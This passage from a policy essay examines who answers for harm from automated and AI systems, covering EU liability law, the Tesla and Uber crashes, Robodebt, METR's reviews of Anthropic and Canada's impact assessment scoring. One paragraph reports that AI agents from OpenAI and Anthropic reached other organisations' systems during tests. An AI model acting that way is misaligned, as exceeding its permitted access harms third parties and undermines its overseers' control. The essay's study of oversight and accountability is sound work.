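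The presumption about safety requirements means that the AI Act can indirectly affect compensation cases. If the dosing software hid the patient's weight from the nurse, so that the nurse couldn't check the dose, the patient could argue that the software broke Article 14 and should therefore be presumed defective. But the patient couldn't use this argument until the Act's duties for medical devices start in August 2028.

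The nurse's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. Under the directive, a manufacturer whose defective product contributed to an injury must pay in full even if a third party's act or omission also contributed. It can then try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. The manufacturer therefore can't reduce the patient's compensation by arguing that the staff overseeing its software should have caught the error. It could pay less if the patient herself had been at fault.

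Manufacturers can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence may matter for AI models that behave in ways their developers did not expect. Manufacturers can also argue that the defect arose after the sale, but not if it came from an update they supplied or from their failure to supply one that safety required. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back into use counts as a manufacturer itself. A hospital that retrained the dosing software could therefore take on both new duties under the AI Act and new liability under the directive.

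### Refused loans and lost money

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not a wrongly refused loan. The same limit applies to AI agents, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A company that sells an agent under its own brand must compensate people the agent injures, but not people whose money it loses, and JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer.

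The applicant's best claim is probably under the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation when a breach of its rules has harmed them. If he proves the breach and the harm, the lender must pay unless it can show that it was in no way responsible. But a wrong prediction is not necessarily a breach, so he might have to show that the lender used inaccurate data or made a solely automated decision without the required safeguards.

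Suing may not be worth the trouble for the applicant. If he borrowed €15,000 elsewhere at 9% instead of 6%, the refusal cost him at most €450 in extra interest in the first year, which is less than a lawyer would charge to review the file. The lender makes 200 errors a month. If half of them are refusals with similar costs, applicants lose up to €45,000 in first-year interest on each month's refusals, but none of them loses enough to justify suing.

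The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made some of these cases easier for claimants. They would still have had to show fault, but a court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system and, in some circumstances, presumed that the fault had caused the system's harmful output. Because the directive built on national fault rules, it could have covered discrimination and financial loss where those rules did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, as Bauer notes, and has not proposed a replacement.

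The European Parliament returned to the argument in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on amending the AI Act, replied that the Act was already a full rulebook. Kokalari's reply is more convincing on preventing harm than on compensating victims, since fines under the Act go to the state.

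Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached other organisations' systems during tests. Product liability law is badly suited to such cases. A developer can avoid liability by proving that it had not put the product on the market or into service, and only people, not companies, can claim compensation. A hacked company would have to rely on ordinary national law and would usually need to prove that the developer had been careless. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, wants a new law to cover testing and development as well.

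### Blaming the machine

A defendant might also argue that the AI made the decision itself. Constantino warns that describing AI as fully autonomous invites "cunning legal arguments" that shift responsibility to a machine, which has no legal personality and so can't be sued. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal decided a small claims case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. According to the tribunal, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

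Under a California law known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot defend themselves by saying that the AI caused it autonomously. The law doesn't make anyone liable who wasn't before. Defendants can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that someone else was partly at fault or that they couldn't have foreseen what happened.

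The last of these arguments may prove similar to the one California banned. If a shopping agent sends a customer's money to a fraudster, its developer can't argue that the agent chose to do so, but can argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the agent to trust that website. A court would then have to decide how much unpredictable behaviour a developer should expect from a product designed to act without instructions for each step. AB 316 leaves that question open, but it does make the defendant discuss its own conduct.

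### Naming someone in advance

Some laws require firms to name the person responsible before anything goes wrong. The UK introduced such a regime for banks in 2016 and later extended it to many other financial firms. These firms must get regulators' approval for their most senior managers and record what each one is responsible for. When a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise her personally if they can show that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. The regime doesn't require a manager specifically for AI, so responsibility for a credit model would normally fall to whoever runs lending, risk or technology.

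A case about ordinary software shows how this works. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed, leaving many people unable to reach their money. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its supplier properly. The regulator did not need to trace the faulty code to a particular person to establish who was responsible, and the engineers who had worked on the system did not have to pay anything.

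If the lender were a British bank, its clerk would therefore be an unlikely target, and a senior manager would have a personal reason to ask whether 58 seconds per file was enough. But the manager would answer to the regulators, not to the applicant, who would still have to claim against the bank. The duty to show that she took reasonable steps may also lead her to spend money on policies and signatures that look good later, even if spending it on a second clerk would make the loans safer.

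The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and it assigns internal roles without creating personal penalties like those in British finance. According to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, the code requires providers of the most powerful models to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and checking independently that the arrangements work. Providers must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

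The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility from a person to a company. Each self-driving car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers for how the car drives itself. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted if, for example, the car speeds or drives dangerously while driving itself. She is still responsible for other duties, such as insurance and children's seat belts. If the car asks her to take over, she must do so within a set time, after which she is responsible for the driving again.

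A regulator can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation if its cars drive badly. Victims don't need to wait for this, because a separate 2018 law requires the car's insurer to pay them first. The insurer then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The government planned to fully implement the 2024 Act in the second half of 2027.

The immunity covers only cars that nobody has to supervise. The driver of a car at SAE level 2 must supervise it constantly and keeps all of her usual liability, even though she may be just as bored as a user-in-charge and has been told to trust the same kind of software on the same road.

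### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the people nearest to a complex automated system can take the blame for its failures, even though they had only limited control over what it did. Their blame protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish examined the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, public accounts concentrated on mistakes by the operators or pilots, even though confusing controls and automation had helped to cause those mistakes.

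If she is right, the nearest person will be blamed more than their control justifies. People most often cite the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car driving itself at night hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the test operator, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's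 poor safety assessment, weak supervision of its operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors.

In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' probation. The criminal outcome closely fits Elish's prediction. But the safety board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and Vasquez had more control than a clerk with 58 seconds and a score. The better criticism is that Uber gave one person a dull job likely to make her inattentive and did little to check whether she was watching.

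The second case concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he bent down to look for his phone and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph, hitting a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

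In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It set total compensation at about $129 million, with Tesla's share at $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal was pending as of 9 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

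The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with other business groups in support of Tesla, replies that none of these features was standard in 2019. It also points out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's own speed control. McGee therefore had more than minimal control of the car. If the verdict stands, it will show that a jury can assign a driver most of the blame for a crash and still hold the manufacturer partly responsible.

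Under Florida's rules for dividing compensation, the victims could collect the other $86 million or so only from McGee. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the bystanders all of their compensation if the car was defective, though the directive provides no punitive damages.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a software supplier can be responsible for decisions its customers consider their own. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection allegedly arrived before two in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

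In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to its software. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed it to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. No recruiter is a defendant, which doesn't fit the crumple zone pattern, probably because recruiters have little money and, if Mobley is right, many applications never reached one.

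The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 is harder to judge. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that it killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, whose software helped the military strike targets, says there is no evidence that the software was at fault. That software reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the person who approved the strike had the time and information to refuse it.

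These cases give Elish's idea only partial support. Prosecutors can pursue the operator more easily than the company, because it is simpler to prove that one person looked away than that an organisation made that lapse likely. In civil cases, lawyers have a strong reason to pursue whoever can pay. The nearest human is therefore probably most exposed to criminal charges, dismissal and public blame, and less to large compensation claims.

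### Strict liability or fault

Victims have to show that someone was careless under a fault rule, but under strict liability they only have to show that the product or activity harmed them. Product liability law also requires them to show a defect. Suppose a medical device injures ten people a year, costing each of them €100,000, and the manufacturer could prevent four of those injuries by spending €300,000 a year. It should do so, because the four injuries cost €400,000.

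Suppose a device causes ten injuries a year, with losses of €100,000 each, and the manufacturer could prevent four of them by spending €300,000 a year on safety. Under a fault rule, a manufacturer that does nothing owes compensation only for those four injuries, and only to victims who can prove their case. If one in four can, it pays about €100,000 a year, which is less than the safety measures would cost. Under strict liability with strong presumptions, nine in ten of all the victims might recover compensation. Making the device safer would then cut the manufacturer's payments from €900,000 to €540,000 a year, saving more than the safety measures cost. Strict liability also helps the other six victims, who would get nothing under a fault rule because the manufacturer was not at fault for their injuries.

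The difference is smaller in practice because courts often decide whether a design is defective by asking whether the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which is close to asking whether it was careless. Florida law includes such a test, and the business groups supporting Tesla argue that the jury misapplied it. They call large awards for human error an "innovation tax" and warn that manufacturers will leave out useful safety features if including one leads juries to demand more. They also mention trade-offs, such as a car that brakes for imaginary hazards and gets hit from behind. These are fair points about design, although the groups represent manufacturers and insurers that would pay such awards.

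Evidence from other industries on whether liability discourages innovation is mixed. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that American manufacturers facing higher liability costs generally did more research on their products, except where the costs were very high. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that patents on new medical implants fell sharply after a wave of implant lawsuits that also threatened suppliers of the raw materials. The second result may matter more for AI, since many products depend on a few general-purpose models. If developers of those models feared liability for every use, they might refuse to supply hospitals and lenders, or forbid high-risk uses in their terms, which Article 25 already gives them a reason to do.

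Insurance can spread the cost if insurers are willing to offer it. Bauer models a supplier that promises to pay customers if its human oversight fails, because they have no other way of knowing that the oversight is real. To cover a customer's loss on average, the promised payment must be at least the loss divided by the probability of proving the failure. If the loss is €100,000 and the customer can prove the failure half the time, the supplier must promise at least €200,000. Courts in some countries would reduce that payment to the actual loss, and many suppliers could not pay the full amount without insurance.

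Bauer argues that insurers' exclusions for generative AI, introduced in January 2026, could make such promises worthless, and that courts might remain unwilling to enforce the promises even after cover returned. This result comes from a theoretical model. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, chose the model's values to match legal sources instead of estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has yet accepted the legal argument the result depends on.

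The case for strict liability is fairly strong for physical injuries, because victims can't inspect the software and the manufacturer can include the cost of compensation in its price. Strict liability works less well for loans. If the lender had to pay for every wrong refusal but not for every wrong approval, it would protect itself by lending to more people who can't repay. Wrong refusals would also be hard to identify, because experienced assessors often disagree. A fault rule with a duty to disclose evidence and a presumption against lenders that can't explain a refusal would avoid most of that problem. The rule the Commission withdrew was much like this. An applicant who lost €450 would still need someone to combine many small claims.

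## Records and audits as proof of accountability

The rejected applicant has to find out what happened before he can claim anything. Suppose a credit agency wrongly reported that he still owed €4,000 on a car loan. The model gave him a low score, the clerk approved the refusal, and he got a letter saying he didn't meet the lender's criteria. The lender has a named owner for the model, a risk policy and a full set of documents. These make it look accountable, but they don't show that anyone could reconstruct his refusal or make the lender correct it.

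### From refusal to remedy

Other people hold most of the evidence he needs:

| What he has to find out | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether software was involved | A notice, or a line in the refusal letter | Lender |
| Why the lender refused him | The data about him and their effect on his score | Lender and credit agency |
| Whether that explanation is true | Logs, model version, cut-off score, what the clerk saw | Lender and supplier |
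| Whether anyone broke a rule | Instructions for use, impact assessment, test results | Supplier, lender and sometimes an authority |
| Whether the lender has put it right | A new decision, a corrected credit record, any payment | Lender and credit agency |

The AI Act will require the lender to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them. The supplier must also register the system in an EU database, but a private lender doesn't have to register its use of the system. An applicant could therefore find the product in the database without learning that it had scored him. EU consumer credit law should help applicants sooner. Under a 2023 directive that was due to apply from 20 November 2026, a lender that uses automated processing in a credit assessment must tell a rejected applicant that it did, and the applicant can ask for an explanation and a human review.

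Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, where other EU law doesn't already provide one. The right covers decisions that a person makes using the system's output, so it still applies when a clerk signs off on the decision. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably do little for borrowers before December 2027.

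In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified how much a company has to explain under the GDPR. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

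The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't follow them. It may be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. The loan applicant would spot the mistake at once from a single sentence saying that his score would have been 655 instead of 590 without the car loan, and that the lender requires 620.

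A clear explanation can still be false, as the Austrian woman's good score suggests. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over the formula, the woman's values for each factor and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that the explanation could be checked. The company objected that this would reveal trade secrets. The EU judges ruled that a company that objects on these grounds must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then decides how much the person may see, so in some cases only an official will be able to check the explanation.

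An Austrian court had already ruled in the complainant's favour in October 2019, finding that the company had broken the GDPR, and that decision became final. The city of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the decision but refused because it thought the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the decision. The EU ruling came more than five years after the Austrian one and sent the case back to Vienna. An auditor counting favourable decisions in 2020 would have recorded her complaint as a success.

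### What a log can prove

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Banks keep theirs with the records that financial services law requires, and may have to keep them longer. If a lender outside those rules refused an applicant on 3 March, it could have deleted the log by the time he complained in October.

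The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May 2026 and may change before its planned publication in May 2027. It would extend the retention period for logs when harm is irreversible, until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. The provider would assess which situations involve irreversible harm. Losing a house might qualify, but a provider that thinks of refusals only as lost sales may not consider it.

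The draft describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. The applicant's refusal could pass that test even though it was wrong, because the right version of the model ran as the supplier designed it and the error came from the credit agency's data.

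The draft also has a section on recording who reviewed the results of remote biometric identification systems, because the AI Act requires the logs of these systems to identify the people who verified each match. The Act has no equivalent rule for credit scoring, so a lender's log could comply without showing which clerk approved a refusal or how long the clerk had the file open.

Even a lender that wants to explain a refusal may lack the evidence, Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026). Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds that shaped the result. The supplier may also have replaced the model since the decision.

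An auditor can test this by picking 50 old refusals at random and asking the lender to rerun each one with the same data, model version and cut-off. If 40 produce the original score, the lender can reproduce 80% of its decisions. The auditor would learn more from that figure than from confirming that the lender has a logging policy. The test is harder with language models, which can give different answers to the same input, so the lender must also have kept the original output.

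### What public registers leave out

Impact assessments and registers are supposed to let outsiders examine a system before anything goes wrong. The lender's fundamental rights assessment must state which groups its system is likely to affect, what risks they face and what the lender will do if those risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints. But the lender doesn't have to publish it. Canada's federal government publishes assessments of its own automated systems.

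The UK and the Netherlands have public registers of algorithms used by government. The UK made its transparency standard mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 records had been published by January 2025. Nobody had a complete list of the tools in use, so the share covered by these records was unknown.

In October 2024 the Dutch Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems, of which about 5%, or roughly 22, were in the public register. The register had several hundred entries by then, but many were for simpler algorithms or came from municipalities, so its size was a poor measure of how much of the government's AI it covered. The count of 433 also left out any systems that the organisations did not know about or chose not to report.

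Neither register covers private lenders. An entry usually describes a tool's purpose, its data and the role of staff, and may explain how to appeal. It doesn't show how many people appealed, how many won or how long they waited, so a reader can't judge from it whether the appeals process works.

### Comparing possible indicators

| Indicator | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
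| Complete logs | Someone could reconstruct a decision | Perhaps nobody ever does |
| Published assessments | The organisation considered the risks | They describe plans, not results |
| Independent audits | An outsider examined the system | The organisation may choose what the outsider sees |
| Time to remedy | How quickly complaints lead to a correction | It leaves out everyone who doesn't complain |
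| Sanctions imposed | An authority used its powers | A low number may mean good conduct or few inspections |

The last two measures are closest to the purpose of accountability because they record consequences, but both depend on someone finding the errors. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 100 people in a month, ten of them complain, and it corrects eight of those refusals within two weeks. It can truthfully report that it upholds 80% of justified complaints within two weeks, although 92 of the 100 wrongful refusals were not corrected.

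To find the other 92, an auditor has to look at refusals that nobody challenged. If the lender refuses 3,000 people a month, an expert could recheck a random 300 in 50 hours, at ten minutes each, and would expect to find about ten mistakes. The estimated monthly total could then be anywhere from about 40 to 160, which is imprecise but enough to show that ten complaints are only a small part of the problem.

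Sanctions have the same weakness. State auditors found potential violations of New York City's law on hiring tools, most of which the city's inspectors had missed. The city's own count had therefore suggested nearly perfect compliance.

### How an inquiry reconstructed Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly calculated benefit debts from annual tax data. In an early external review in 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended improvements but did not conclude that the scheme was unlawful. A royal commission, an inquiry with the power to compel witnesses and documents, reached a very different conclusion in July 2023.

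The commission used emails, drafts and the testimony of more than 100 witnesses to work out who had known what. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law didn't allow officials to calculate debts by averaging annual income. The proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 nevertheless indicated that no change in the law was necessary. In 2018 an outside law firm reached the same conclusion as the government's lawyers, but the department left the firm's advice as a draft. The commission also found that officials had misled the Ombudsman.

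By then the government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. It began refunding them in 2020 and agreed to pay another A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after victims' lawyers reopened the case using evidence the commission had uncovered.

Officials faced milder consequences. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission reported that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Those still employed received penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotions, but those who had left could not be penalised this way. The national anti-corruption body first declined to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

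System logs would have been little help in this case, because they would probably have shown the software averaging people's incomes as officials intended. The inquiry needed the legal advice and the drafts, and the power to obtain them from people who did not want to share them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI companies also voluntarily invite outside reviewers. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. In a review published in May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but based this partly on evidence that had appeared since the report. METR found the evidence in the report itself inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

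Anthropic later gave METR more access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

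METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up.

The access let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. The company's public August report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two but called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July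 was low, but said that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

However, outsiders cannot repeat METR's work. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Disclosing these gaps is better than leaving them unmarked, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

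A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full version. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the evidence but did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it with the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. The EU's Court of Justice resolved the conflict over trade secrets much as Byrne proposed, except that Dun & Bradstreet has a legal duty to hand over the disputed information.

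### Paperwork or a real check

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often examine an organisation's systems of control instead of its work, and that organisations then reshape themselves to be easy to audit. Such an auditor would check whether the lender has an owner for its model, a signed impact assessment and a training record for its clerk. The lender could have all three while the clerk approved files without reading them and the applicant was still waiting for an explanation.

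A company can also end a voluntary review. Two months before METR published its assessment, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, wasn't independent enough and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Novelli and colleagues borrow the phrase "grace-and-favour reporting" for accounts given without recognising anyone's authority to demand them, and a review that the company can cancel comes close to that.

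METR's record partly answers the criticism. It published unwelcome findings about Anthropic in May and again in November, which a captured reviewer would have been less likely to do. But it couldn't order the company to correct anything, and the terms of its reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents employee-like access as a way for the company to be publicly accountable for its decisions when it can't publish the underlying information. Such access can make the company's public statements more accurate, but someone else has to impose any consequences.

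Power's criticism applies most strongly to audits where the organisation chooses the evidence and faces no consequences for failing. It is a weak argument against keeping records, because the royal commission could not have reconstructed Robodebt without them. Regulators could avoid much empty paperwork by asking for fewer policies and testing more decisions. A data protection authority can already demand the lender's files, order the lender to correct inaccurate data, and fine it.

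Such an authority could start with the one applicant who complained. If it traced his refusal to the credit agency's error, it could make the lender search for everyone else with the same error in their file. If 60 applicants had been refused because of the error, correcting only his record would leave the other 59 with refusals they had no reason to question.

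## Combining the three into one risk rating

A government with hundreds of automated systems has to decide which ones to examine in the detail that a data protection authority can give to one refused loan. Some governments therefore give each system a risk rating, which determines how strict the rules are. Canada's federal government adds up points from a long questionnaire, Singapore has used a simple matrix, and two American researchers have proposed a formula that expresses the risk in money. Such a rating can allow a good result on one measure to offset a bad result on another, which is safe only if one safeguard can substitute for the other.

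### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since April 2020. It covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, which are those that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies even if an officer makes the final decision. It covers software that only summarises a client's file for an officer, but not software that checks whether all the mandatory fields are filled in. The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions and to no private companies.

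Before a department uses such a system, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* divides the points as follows:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
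| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Data quality, procedural fairness and privacy measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The mitigation score has no effect until it reaches 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 points. The department then deducts 15% from the raw impact score. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels. The level determines how much people must be involved, who outside the project must review the system and who must approve it. The table below uses the wording proposed in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), ahead of the directive's latest amendment in June 2025:

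| Level and score | Human involvement | Outside review | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact (0–25%) | The system can decide alone, but staff check its quality and can override it | None | Assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme |
| II, moderate (26–50%) | Same as level I | At least one expert | Same as level I |
| III, high (51–75%) | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | At least one expert | Deputy head, the department's top official |
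| IV, very high (76–100%) | Same as level III | At least two experts | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The directive therefore uses automation, oversight and accountability at different points. A system falls under the directive if it automates a decision to any degree, and its risk rating then determines the oversight required and how senior an official must answer for it. The experts who review the system can come from universities, other public bodies or contractors, and the department must publish their review or a summary.

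The 15% deduction lets a department trade one safeguard for another. A system with a raw score of 96 is at 57%, which puts it in level III. If its mitigation score is 61, it stays at level III and a person must make every final decision. With one more mitigation point, the raw score falls to 81.6, or 48%, and the system can decide alone. The extra point could come from consulting another group or publishing a document. A department can also miss 15 of the 77 mitigation points and still get the deduction, so it could qualify without keeping a log of overrides.

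Staff who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard its staff are unsure about. But for questions about risks, a department that never looked for a problem can get a lower risk rating than one that looked and found it.

### A benefits model that scored 30 points

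Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for its Machine Learning Workload project show how the scoring works in practice. The department pays unemployment benefits and has to recalculate them when it receives new information about a claim. It had about 300,000 recalculations to do each year from 2013, and over 1.7 million during the pandemic. Its model predicts whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme closes the claims for which the model predicts no change, and officers concentrate on the rest. Staff check some of the closed claims at random, and recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it.

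The project's raw score was 30:

| Reason for the points | Points |
|---|---|
| Data, including personal information, several sources and links to other IT systems | 18 |
| Expected effects, how long they last and whether they are reversible | 7 |
| Partial automation | 2 |
| Delays if the department didn't use the system | 2 |
| The decision concerns social assistance | 1 |

The links to other IT systems added four points, twice as many as partial automation. The mitigation score was 29, including two points because staff could override the system, one because overrides were logged, and two because the department had assigned accountability for the system.

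Measured against today's maximum scores, the project's raw score is 18% and its mitigation score is 38%. It would get no deduction and would stay at level I, as it was when the department filed the assessment. But the questions have changed since then. An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts in the June 2025 update. If the project scored 14 more points on the new form, it would be at level II and need an outside reviewer.

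The revision also changed how the form treats oversight and accountability. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists the question about assigned accountability among the risk questions, so a good answer no longer counts towards the deduction. The form still includes a question on whether the department logs overrides, but no longer has a separate one on whether staff can override the system. It now includes one on whether staff have had training on automation bias. Level I has become stricter too. When the department filed its assessment, a level I system needed no public notice, staff training or approval, and the 2024 proposal added all three.

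Some of the department's answers are hard to accept. It expected little or no effect on people's economic interests, reasoning that the model was 90% accurate at spotting claims that needed no change. If this means that 90% of the closed claims needed no change, closing 100,000 would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit, some of them underpaid. If it means that the model recognises 90% of the claims that need no change, the figure doesn't show how many claims the programme closed by mistake. Either way, someone who doesn't know they are underpaid has no reason to ask for a recalculation. The department also reported both that the system was linked to other IT systems, which added risk points, and that it had no connection to any other system, which earned a mitigation point.

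The level can also depend on the version of the form. Employment and Social Development Canada had rated a closely related model for the same backlog at level II with only 27 points, presumably because the earlier form had a lower maximum score.

Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, found that departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them on immigration systems. Kaye warns that numerical ratings can create risks of their own when people make errors or misread them. But immigration lawyers told her that the published answers were their main public source of information about the software that affects their clients. The answers may therefore be more useful than the score, and they let outsiders spot contradictions that a score of 30 would not reveal.

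### Singapore's matrix and its rules for agents

In January 2020, Singapore's regulators published the second edition of their voluntary Model AI Governance Framework. Under the framework, a company rates both the likelihood and the severity of harm from its system as high or low. The ratings help it choose between a human in the loop, who keeps full control while the AI only advises; a human over the loop, who supervises and can take over; and no human oversight of individual decisions. In the framework's example, an online shop can recommend food products without human involvement because a bad recommendation does little harm.

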